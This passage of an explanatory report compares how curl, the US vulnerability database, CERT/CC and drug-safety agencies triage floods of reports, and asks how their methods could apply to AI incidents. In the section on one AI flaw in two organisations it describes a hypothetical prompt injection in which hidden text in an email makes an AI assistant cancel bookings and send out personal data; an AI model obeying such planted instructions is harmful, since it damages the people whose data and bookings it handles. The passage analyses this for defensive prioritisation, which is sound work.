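
Asking for a reproducer helps weed out fabricated reports, since an invented bug won't trigger. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg (2026) asks for a reproducer, a patch and a short opening paragraph written by a human. He points out that the team otherwise has to write the reproducer itself. But a reproducer can't show whether a bug matters. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers, and 41 of them described real problems, yet only five were vulnerabilities.

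When someone proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automated jobs test it, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. No such test exists for a claim that a bug is dangerous. The team also runs AI tools on its own code, which may catch flaws before release, but outside reports have kept coming.

In July 2026 the curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month, except from paying customers. Only one person seems to have disregarded the notice, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the email. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The expected rush in August did not come immediately, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 14 August that the rate of reports was still rather low. But on 5 September he wrote that the team had an "extensive queue", mostly from Aisle.

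The pause may not have harmed users, but the evidence is limited. On 15 September the team received a report of its first high-severity flaw since 2023, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Had the report come in early July, it could have waited nearly a month.

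No company bought a support contract during the pause, even though Stenberg had promised to keep serving customers who had one. The shortage of reviewers is therefore partly a shortage of funding, although a newly hired developer would need time to learn how curl behaves.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but considers unavoidable. The change spreads the work among more people but doesn't reduce the total. The team can't dismiss low-severity flaws altogether. If it refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number (the public identifier for a known flaw), the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one.

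### Do reporters still deserve an answer?

When Filippo Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, he told new members that vulnerability reports were special. A maintainer could ignore an ordinary bug report but owed a security researcher a prompt reply, an investigation and public credit. In return, the researcher gave the project an insight it lacked and kept the vulnerability secret until users had a fix.

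In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither half of this exchange is worth much now. Maintainers can run AI models that find flaws about as well as almost any researcher, so the insight is no longer scarce. Attackers can run the same models, so secrecy protects users less. The ability to tell which findings are real is scarce, but a stranger can't supply it because the maintainer has no reason to trust the stranger's judgment. So reading the security inbox is no better a use of time than reading a model's raw output. Valsorda had recently argued that curl's July pause went too far, but while writing the essay he found that he had no argument left against it.

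One example in Stenberg's slides supports the claim that expert review is scarce. The firm Contrast Security described an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security products, so it may have picked a striking case, but even if the gap were a tenth as large, review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

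Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports. He argues that a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users when AI found it, and some of the team also have contracts that require them to supply secure releases. At the spring confirmation rate, a team that threw away ten reports unread would expect to miss one or two real vulnerabilities, probably minor ones.

Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, makes a broader case for answering reports in *Needle problem?* (2026). Bugcrowd designed its queues never to reject a real vulnerability. A false alarm takes an hour of the reviewer's time, but wrongly rejecting a report loses the bug and the reporter's goodwill, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Ellis still supports the principle but admits that it breaks down when plausible but wrong reports arrive in huge numbers, because reviewers give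 each one the benefit of the doubt. Fox (2026), at the software company Red Hat, likewise argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite the speed of AI.

Curl's experience suggests that Valsorda is right about judgment but that his claim about insight is premature. An Anthropic employee found the September flaw with the company's new scanner. Curl's maintainers had missed it even though they were already using AI tools. Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one low-severity problem in its first scan of curl that spring. Outsiders with newer tools, or more skill in using them, were still finding flaws that the maintainers could not. Valsorda conceded in a footnote that not everyone could run the best models yet, and expected freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. As they do, more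 people will find the same flaws, which is already why curl receives duplicate reports.

His argument also makes an exception for reporters the project already trusts. Reading Aisle's reports first would be sensible, given its record. But most of curl's reporters are unknown to the project, and if it never read the rest of the reports, it would miss the occasional serious vulnerability that one of them finds.

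### Beyond curl

The fabricated reports of 2025 affected curl more than most projects. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that curl's report numbers had risen sharply while theirs had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg doesn't know why. The good reports of 2026 are reaching many more projects. His October slides list more than two dozen with the same overload, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python.

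AI use has also spread in bounty programmes that kept paying. One is run by Wordfence, which pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress websites. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to Wordfence made with some AI help rose from 16 per cent in late November 2025 to about 66 per cent by the following spring. Submitters disclose their own AI use, so the real share may be higher.

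Large companies have the same problem, even with far more reviewers. According to figures Ellis relays from a talk by Joe Miller, Microsoft's queue had grown tenfold to about 10,000 reports a month. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42 per cent and then fell to 24 per cent. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so 2,400 such reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers. When Microsoft received 1,000 reports a month, even a 42 per cent share would have needed only three engineers.

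Apple capped the number of reports that one researcher can have open at a time and added waiting periods, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Bynario, an Italian start-up, then used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac and was worth an estimated $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system blocked the report of this flaw because Bynario had reached its limit.

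A cap like Apple's controls the volume of reports well, but it treats a researcher's most serious finding and most trivial one alike. It also penalises anyone who finds many flaws, and that person is now as likely to belong to a skilled team with a good model as to be a spammer. Apple could keep the cap and let researchers replace a waiting report with a more serious one. Researchers would then do some of the ranking, with almost no extra work for reviewers. Ellis accepts limits as a temporary measure but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone is allowed to report it.

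Evidence from the wider profession is weaker. Participants at a July 2026 CVE Program meeting complained of duplicates, hallucinations and poor triage tools, though some said that AI helped them write better reports, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). In a survey of 200 security practitioners by ProjectDiscovery (2026), two-thirds spent more time checking findings by hand than fixing vulnerabilities. ProjectDiscovery paid for the survey and sells software that detects vulnerabilities, so it benefits if checking by hand looks like a serious problem. The survey was also about the effects of AI-assisted coding, and many of the findings may have come from practitioners' own scanners rather than outside reporters.

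## How CERTs and the US vulnerability database ration analysis

When curl's maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they can write and publish the fix themselves. Other flaws need outside help because the software's maker doesn't respond or the same flaw is in many companies' products. Everyone who runs the software also has to find out whether the flaw affects them. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) and the staff of a US government vulnerability database do much of this work for the whole industry, and both groups now state publicly which flaws they will leave to others.

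### From a report to a database record

A researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital infusion pump and gets no reply from the manufacturer can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help. Its staff check the report, contact the manufacturer and try to agree on a publication date, so that a fix is ready when attackers learn of the flaw. This process is called coordinated disclosure. For many flaws, the researcher and the manufacturer deal with each other directly, without CERT/CC.

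The flaw then gets a CVE number, its public identifier. The product's maker or a security research group typically assigns the number, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, automatically copies the new record within about an hour (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In a step NIST calls enrichment, NVD analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness, useful references and a list of affected products and versions. The product list lets a hospital's software check automatically whether the hospital owns an affected pump, so that no one there has to read the record and look.

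### Which cases CERT/CC takes

CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the flaw isn't severe or its staff lack time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Its *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* gives more specific criteria. Staff decline reports that aren't credible. They also decline a case if nobody has contacted a supplier yet, unless the flaw involves several suppliers, is extremely useful to attackers and significantly threatens public safety. They may tell the reporter to write to the supplier first and come back if there is no reply.

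These criteria favour cases where CERT/CC's help would make a difference, which aren't always the most serious. A dangerous flaw may not need a coordinator if the supplier is responsive. Some of the criteria are also easy to apply. Anyone can check whether the reporter has written to the supplier, for example, and only the reports that pass need an expert.

Once CERT/CC accepts a case, the supplier has 45 days from the first attempt at contact before CERT/CC starts planning to publish, unless CERT/CC and the reporter agree on another date. CERT/CC's *Coordinator Publication Decision* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw or others are discussing it publicly. The deadline stops a slow supplier from keeping a case open indefinitely. But CERT/CC expects to publish only about cases it coordinates, so the supplier in a declined case faces no publication deadline from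 CERT/CC.

Carnegie Mellon has also had an AI security incident response team since late 2023. CERT/CC's criteria suit some AI flaws well, such as a jailbreak that works on six companies' models, where no company is the obvious one to coordinate the others. The 45-day deadline suits jailbreaks less well, because a company can seldom fix one completely in that time.

### How the NVD fell behind

NVD analysts work for a contractor. They generally kept up with new records until February 2024, when the contract lapsed and analysis almost stopped. The contract was reserved for small businesses, and the contractor no longer qualified after a larger company bought it. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that managers had known of this problem since at least July 2022. CISA also did not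 renew its funding, which had been nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's total. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts weren't fully trained until November.

NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, so the analysts had to finish roughly 6,150 records a month, including 3,250 old ones and about 2,900 new ones. They had never finished more than 5,000 in a month, and the Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have finished only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

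A shortage of analysts explains only part of this. In 2025 they enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026), while about 48,000 new ones arrived. If the Inspector General's estimate of 5,300 a month is right, the same analysts could have enriched 63,600 that year, enough to handle every new record and cut the backlog by more than 15,000. But managers were still giving them other work, such as answering emails from the public.

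That was no longer possible by mid-2026. The table uses Epoch AI's monthly counts of published CVE records and assumes that the NVD could analyse 5,300 records a month.

| Period | New records per month | Share the NVD could analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | All |
| January–March 2026 | 4,900 | All |
| April–June 2026 | 6,800 | 78% |
| July–September 2026 | 12,300 | 43% |
| October–November 2026 | 17,100 | 31% |

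A researcher at the security company VulnCheck, quoted in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), attributes most of the rise to AI tools that search code for flaws. Early in 2026 FIRST, the association of response teams, forecast about 50,000 new CVEs for the year, and an engineer at Cisco forecast 70,135. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported that the forecast had risen to 96,000 by mid-September. The actual total passed 106,000 by the end of November, so an agency that had hired enough analysts for even the highest forecast would still have had too few.

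NIST calls the NVD key national infrastructure, but tried to run it after losing about half of its funding. The Inspector General wrote that the official in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers replied that the division had asked, and had received one-off sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, which didn't fill the gap.

### Where the analysts' time went

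Analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time on each record assigning severity scores and listing affected products, and the product lists took the most time. They match each product to NIST's dictionary of standard names and add new names by hand. Some suppliers try to submit their own lists, but even large ones get the format wrong, and the analysts then redo them. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but stopped producing product lists that December, partly because they took so long. Much of the NVD's scarce expert time therefore goes on work close to cataloguing. NIST is building a tool that will let suppliers submit product names in the right format, which could free more analyst time than a few new hires.

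NIST was also slow to use work that CISA had already done. The NVD's software couldn't show who had supplied each piece of information, and NIST didn't want CISA's analysis to look like its own, so it waited until March 2025, when it had updated the software. Meanwhile, the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of analysis, using the same contractor. This wasted about $200,000 over 20 months, less than 2 per cent of the NVD's funding at the 2023 rate.

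Experts disagree about severity scores. The Inspector General had three cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard. Two specialists scored each flaw, and they gave identical answers for only 8 of 69 flaws (12 per cent).

The result is less damning than it looks because a basic CVSS score combines answers to eight questions. Two people who agree on each question 77 per cent of the time will agree on all eight only 12 per cent of the time, and a single different answer may barely change the score. NIST also points out that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score. But by August 2025 nearly 80 per cent of the organisations submitting flaws were providing scores themselves, so the NVD was spending much of its scoring time on flaws that already had scores. NIST argued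 that suppliers might understate their own flaws but gave the Inspector General no evidence that they did.

### The rule since April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to analyse every record. Analysts now give priority to three groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026):

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists those that attackers have already used
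- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

NIST aims to finish the first group within a day, according to SecurityWeek. All other flaws still appear in the database, labelled as not scheduled for analysis. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will carry out "as resources allow". NIST also moved the unanalysed records from before March 2026 into the unscheduled category, which reduced the official backlog without any analysis. NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that already have a score.

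The rule is easy to apply because someone can check whether a product is on a list without understanding the flaw, which saves the analysts' time for analysis. Labelling a record is also more honest than leaving it in a queue without saying so, because a hospital that sees the label knows to look elsewhere. For several months in 2025, the NVD's public dashboard had shown inaccurate figures for records received and under analysis.

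But the rule leaves some users badly protected. If only small dental clinics use a program, a flaw in it can go unanalyzed indefinitely unless attackers exploit it and CISA finds out. The email address helps only people who already suspect that a particular flaw matters to them.

The priority groups may also be too big. Cisco's security researchers counted 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release alone, as reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Federal offices use a lot of Microsoft software. If most of those flaws qualified, one company's monthly release would take up about a quarter of the NVD's capacity.

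NIST hopes that automation will help, and in August it asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database. CISA wants the organisations that submit records of flaws to make them more accurate, which would move some of the analysis to the people who know the product best. The US government is also setting up Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts consider its promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

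### Four questions instead of a score

CERT/CC offers Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to severity scores. SSVC is a set of decision trees, each for a particular kind of organisation and decision. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out the tree for organisations deciding how soon to install a fix, which is based on the answers to four questions.

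| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? | No evidence; public method; active attacks |
| Exposure: how easily can outsiders reach the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Automation: can attackers reliably automate the attack? | No; yes |
| Human impact: how badly could it harm people's safety and the organisation's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

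The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the problem and stopping normal operations if need be.

There are 72 possible combinations of answers. Counting the outcomes shows how much depends on the first question.

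| Exploitation | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 5 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Public method | 2 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Active attacks | 0 | 6 | 15 | 3 |

If nobody knows of an attack or a public attack method, the organisation can wait at least until regular maintenance in 23 of the 24 combinations. This keeps the urgent list short but gives little protection to the first victims of a new attack.

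### One AI flaw in two organisations

In a hypothetical case, a hospital and a museum both use an AI assistant that reads emails from the public and manages bookings. A researcher shows that hidden text in an email can make the assistant cancel other people's bookings and send out their personal details.

An attacker can easily exploit the flaw over the internet, without a password or anyone's help, and can then read and change private data. That gives the flaw a CVSS base score of 9.1 out of 10, which is rated critical. The score is the same for both organisations, and it doesn't change when attacks begin. CVSS has optional adjustments for current threats and local conditions, but someone has to work them out.

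Under SSVC, exposure is open, and the attack is easy to automate because one email can go to thousands of addresses. Human impact is high at the hospital, where a cancelled operation could seriously harm a patient, and low at the museum.

| Situation | CVSS | Hospital | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher has published the attack | 9.1 | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |
| Attackers are using it | 9.1 | Immediate | Out-of-cycle |
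| Attackers are using it, but staff approve everything the assistant does | 9.1 | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |

The third row assumes that staff approval reduces exposure from open to controlled. CERT/CC accepts such a measure only if it reliably interrupts the attack, so a filter that catches most hidden instructions would not be enough. This rules out many of the defences AI companies offer.

CERT/CC also counts a flaw as having a public method if it has a "well-known method of exploitation". Hiding instructions in text is a well-known way to attack AI systems, so an analyst could reasonably skip the "no evidence" branch for every flaw that allows this attack.

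SSVC sensibly divides the expert work between a central team and each organisation. The central team can find out once for everyone whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can automate it, but only the hospital knows what the assistant is connected to and what would happen if it failed. Every organisation therefore needs someone who can answer those last two questions, and a small clinic may find it easier to use a numerical score. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* warns that the method doesn't suit everyone without changes and encourages organisations to define their own questions.

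### What attackers use, and what slips through

Attackers use very few of the flaws that get a CVE number. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1 per cent, according to CyberScoop. Cornelißen reports that the company put the share at a stable level of about 1.4 per cent in 2026.

Severity scores are a poor way to find those few. In November 2026 suppliers and others published 17,223 CVE records, of which 7,995 were scored high or critical. If attackers eventually use 1.4 per cent of all the recorded flaws, that is about 240. Even if all of those were scored high or critical, they would be only 3 per cent of that group. The group also exceeds the NVD's monthly capacity, so ranking by severity alone wouldn't have been selective enough. In Microsoft's October release, 85 flaws were critical, but attackers had used only one flaw of any severity when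 the release came out. They may have used more since.

A forecast of which flaws attackers will use could do better even if it made many mistakes. FIRST runs such a forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose a forecast catches 80 per cent of the flaws attackers will use and wrongly picks 5 per cent of the rest (both rates are invented). For November it would pick about 1,040 flaws, about 190 of them correctly. The NVD's whole team, working full-time, could analyse all 1,040 in under a week, but the forecast would miss about 50 flaws that attackers would use.

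Forecasts based on past attacks may become less accurate as the flaws change. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found AI is changing the types of flaws people discover and their typical risk. The researchers also think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix and so identify the flaw. If so, the days after publication, when a record is waiting for analysis, are becoming more dangerous.

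The number of flaws that attackers use is growing too, though more slowly than the number published. Hinton reports that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. CISA's catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has noticed and reported an attack that uses it, so a flaw that attackers use undetected gets no priority.

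The NVD's clearest failure was its delay in analysing flaws that everyone agreed were urgent. Between February 2024 and December 2025, CISA added 226 flaws to its catalogue that the NVD hadn't yet analysed, which is about ten a month for a team that could handle thousands. The Inspector General considered one weekday a reasonable time to analyse each one, and found that the NVD took longer for 34 per cent, or about 77 flaws. These delays mattered because federal agencies generally had two weeks to fix a flaw in the catalogue.

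NIST has said that it always gave these flaws priority and that none are in the backlog. Both statements may be true, since analysts can put a record first in principle and still finish it late. A shortage of analysts can't easily explain delays to only ten records a month. NIST had told its analysts which records to put first but had set no deadline for finishing them. The one-day target of April 2026 fixes this if someone measures whether NIST meets it.

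### Using these methods for AI incidents

The NVD's separation of listing from analysis would work well for AI incidents. A database could give every credible report a number and a public entry within an hour, analyse a few, and label the others as unanalysed. At the AI Incident Database, an editor has to review a submission before it appears, which can take months. Quick publication is riskier for AI incident reports than for CVE records, because a false incident report is more likely to damage a named person or company. Early entries could leave out names until an editor has checked the report.

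An agency receiving AI incident reports could also adopt the practice of sorting by facts that a non-expert can check. It could put a report first if someone has died or if the system is still running, without waiting for a specialist to judge the cause. The NVD's experience with exploited flaws suggests that the agency should set a deadline for that top group from the start.

SSVC's questions don't carry over to AI incidents because they assume an attacker. For example, the ambulance software from the section on reporting deadlines ranked a man's heart attack as non-urgent. Nobody attacked the software, so there is no evidence of exploitation and nothing for an attacker to automate. If it runs on a closed network, its exposure is small. Even with very high human impact, those answers lead to "scheduled", so the ambulance service could leave a fault that has killed someone until the next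 regular maintenance.

Keeping the tree but changing its questions could fix that. The new questions could be, in order, whether the failure has already hurt anyone, how many people the system affects without a human check, and whether the failure will repeat unless someone intervenes. The ambulance software would then get the most serious answer to every question, and the outcome would be "immediate".

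Identifying the product and version is harder. NVD analysts spend most of their time matching flaws to products, even though they have a version number to look up, and chatbot users often can't supply one. However, a company can correct a chatbot for everyone at once, whereas a flaw in an infusion pump stays dangerous until each hospital installs the fix. But if people have downloaded a model, its developer can't change or recall their copies.

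Many AI harms can't be fixed with a software update. A father who gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice has nothing to install, and the maker of the voice software can ban one fraudster without stopping the next. Secrecy makes little sense in such cases. CERT/CC keeps a flaw secret for 45 days because publishing it earlier would help attackers more than users. If a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, parents can act on a warning the same day, and there is usually no attacker to hinder.

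It is also often unclear whom a coordinator should call. In the ambulance case, the service, the software supplier and the model developer could each reasonably blame one of the others. CERT/CC's long experience with flaws that involve several suppliers would help here more than its deadline or its decision tree. But its staff usually start with a technical flaw that all the suppliers can examine. After an AI incident, the parties may still disagree about whether there was a flaw.

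## How drug-safety agencies find signals in millions of reports

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on sale. As with many AI incidents, reviewers often can't tell at first whether the product caused the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about two million reports of suspected side effects a year, and it uses statistics to identify which combinations of drug and illness are worth an expert's time.

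Pre-approval trials miss many side effects because they are small and short and because they exclude many of the people who later take the drug. Kim, in *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, cites a finding that 32 per cent of 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a prominent new warning, a public alert or a withdrawal.

### From a patient to the database

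Drug-safety agencies rely heavily on spontaneous reporting, in which anyone who suspects a side effect can report it. American patients, doctors and pharmacists can send a report to the FDA or to the drug's manufacturer, which must pass it on to the FDA. About 95 per cent of reports come through manufacturers, according to Kim. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a product, an event and an identifiable reporter. A pharmacist who writes that a customer got a rash after taking a named tablet has supplied all four.

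The reporter doesn't have to show that the drug caused the problem. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* distinguishes an adverse event, which is any unexpected medical problem in someone who has taken a drug, from an adverse reaction, which is a problem the drug caused. The database contains adverse events, and reviewers look for adverse reactions among them.

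Manufacturers have 15 days to report an event to the FDA if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form. Manufacturers send their other American reports in batches, every three months for a new drug's first three years and then once a year.

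Someone with modest training can apply most of this rule by checking the label, but the rule does little to separate urgent reports from the rest. According to the FDA's *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology 2023 Annual Report*, the agency received 2,160,304 reports in 2023, and slightly more than 1.3 million concerned serious events missing from the label, which put 60 per cent of all reports in the priority group. California's 15-day rule for AI incidents avoids this problem only because its definition is so narrow.

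### Who reads two million reports

Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*, counted 2.08 million reports for 2025, with late ones still arriving. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 347,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 190 people. The FDA's reviewers are mostly pharmacists and doctors, grouped by field. According to FDA slides published by the National Academies, each reviewer monitors a set of drugs, receives a weekly inbox of new reports on them and screens the reports by risk. Staffing fell behind the growth in reports long ago. The annual total rose from under 300,000 in 2004 to 1.2 million in 2014, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*.

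Duplicate reports add to reviewers' work. In 2023 the FDA ran software over all 28 million reports in its database to find likely duplicates, which reviewers can then confirm. European regulators had to ask companies to stop creating duplicates, because some were downloading reports, tidying them up and sending them back as new, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*.

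Reviewers look for signals, which are evidence of a possible new link between a drug and a harm, or of a new aspect of a known link, that warrants investigation. Few reports lead to a signal, according to figures in the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Separate cases in those reports | About 1.13 million |
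| Possible signals the agency reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals its safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Recommended changes to a drug's official information | 26 |

The agency covers medicines approved for the whole EU, and national regulators share the rest. Of the 60 confirmed signals, 33 came through the agency, or about one for every 36 of its detailed reviews. The committee was still assessing 21 of the 60 at the end of the year, so the number of changes will probably grow.

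Between February 2018 and December 2025, drug companies sent European regulators 61 separate notices of possible signals, and regulators confirmed one. The EU has dropped the requirement to send these notices. The confirmed count understates what companies find, because they also raise concerns in their regular safety updates. Still, the result suggests that asking companies to do more of the triage can mostly give reviewers more to read.

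### The proportional reporting ratio

Agencies decide where to look by using disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for other drugs. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). This table uses invented numbers for a new drug and liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
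| New drug | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 (c) | 995,000 (d) | 1,000,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure appears in 2 per cent of the new drug's reports and 0.5 per cent of the comparison reports, so the ratio is 4. At the comparison rate, about five of the new drug's reports would have mentioned liver failure instead of 20.

Analysts also check that the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) required a ratio of at least 3 and a chi-square value of at least 4. The chi-square value measures how far the counts depart from the expected pattern. Here it is about 45, so the new drug would easily produce an alert.

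Ratios based on few reports need more caution. A drug with 50 reports, one of which mentions liver failure, also has a ratio of 4. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses reports from around the world for the World Health Organization, uses a measure that pulls such ratios towards 1. A common way to do this is to add half a report to both the observed and the expected number. This lowers the ratio to 2 for the drug with one case, but only to 3.7 for the drug with 20 cases.

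A high ratio justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Doctors may prescribe the new drug to people whose livers are already damaged, or together with another drug that harms the liver. The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the liver. If the new drug caused less nausea and had 500 fewer reports of other events, liver failure would make up 4 per cent of its reports and the ratio would double to 8, even with the same number of liver failure reports.

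The ratio can also be too low. Suppose a lawsuit over an older drug prompts 10,000 new reports of liver failure. The share for "all other drugs" rises to about 1.5 per cent, and the new drug's ratio falls from 4 to 1.3, so the alert disappears even though nothing about the new drug has changed.

### What an expert does after an alert

A reviewer who follows up an alert defines the illness, searches for every report that fits the definition and reads the cases. According to the FDA, no fixed number of reports establishes a safety concern. The agency's reviewers depend on written descriptions of what happened, which the public version of the database omits to protect privacy.

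Kim compares two reports about an imaginary Drug X. In the first, a man took it for a skin infection and, on an unknown date, developed a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. An expert can do almost nothing with this report. The second describes a 60-year-old man whose platelets were normal on the day he started the drug. Fourteen days later he arrived at hospital with bruises, a nosebleed and a platelet count of 7,000 (the lower limit of normal is 150,000). Doctors stopped the drug, and his results returned to normal five days later.

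The timing in the second report fits a reaction to Drug X, and so does the man's recovery after doctors stopped the drug. Specialists call such a recovery a positive dechallenge. The evidence would be stronger if he had restarted the drug and his platelets had fallen again, but few doctors would risk that after such a dangerous reaction. An expert also has to consider other causes. The man was taking four other medicines, and the report doesn't say whether the hospital stopped those too. His infection could have lowered his platelets and then cleared up at about the time doctors stopped Drug X.

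One good report therefore still leaves some doubt. The expert looks for the same pattern in other patients, and three good reports would be more useful for this than twenty poor ones. The expert also looks for a stronger effect at higher doses, similar reactions to related drugs and a plausible biological explanation.

Experts also need to notice when a known side effect takes a worse form. From 2008, the label of the contraceptive implant Implanon warned that the implant occasionally moved, usually by a small distance. Reports later described implants in women's chest walls and in the artery to the lungs, and the FDA approved new warnings in March 2016. A filter that removed every event already on the label could have hidden these cases.

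Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* that software can check reports for missing details and find duplicates, but that experts still have to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. One reason they give is that nobody has set out experts' reasoning in steps a computer could follow. This may become less of an obstacle, since current AI models can do many tasks without written steps. Checking the models' answers will still be hard, because in most cases nobody knows for certain whether the drug was responsible.

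### Ranking alerts with vigiRank

The PRR treats a detailed hospital report and a one-line complaint as equal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's vigiRank also takes the quality of the evidence into account. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, describe the five features it uses for each combination of drug and reaction:

- whether the reaction is disproportionately common in reports about the drug
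- how many reports are nearly complete
- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written description
- how many countries they come from.

A statistical model fitted to past data combines these into a score between 0.011 and 0.34. A combination with a disproportionate number of reports and nothing else in its favour scores only 0.023. A fictional example with eight reports, of which three are recent, three are nearly complete and three have written descriptions, scores 0.19.

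The centre began using vigiRank in 2014. Staff worked down the list from the highest score, and experts examined the most promising combinations in depth. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff had reviewed combinations as they first crossed a threshold for disproportionality. Both sets of combinations included only new drugs and especially serious reactions, with at most 30 reports from at least two countries.

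| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reviews | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth expert reviews | 18 | 215 |
| Signals found | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Initial reviews per signal | 32 | 84 |
| In-depth reviews per signal | 3 | 11 |

The saving in in-depth reviews matters most because these take far more expert time. But factors other than the five features could explain much of the improvement. Staff using vigiRank read only the top of a ranked list, while their predecessors read everything that crossed the threshold, and a list ranked by disproportionality might also have done better than the old method. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods. With only six signals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 per cent.

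The comparison also doesn't show how many real signals were further down the list. A reaction that doctors in one poor country describe briefly will rank low however dangerous it is. Well-documented reports are more likely to be reviewed, as at the AI Incident Database, where complete submissions go first.

### Side effects that go unreported

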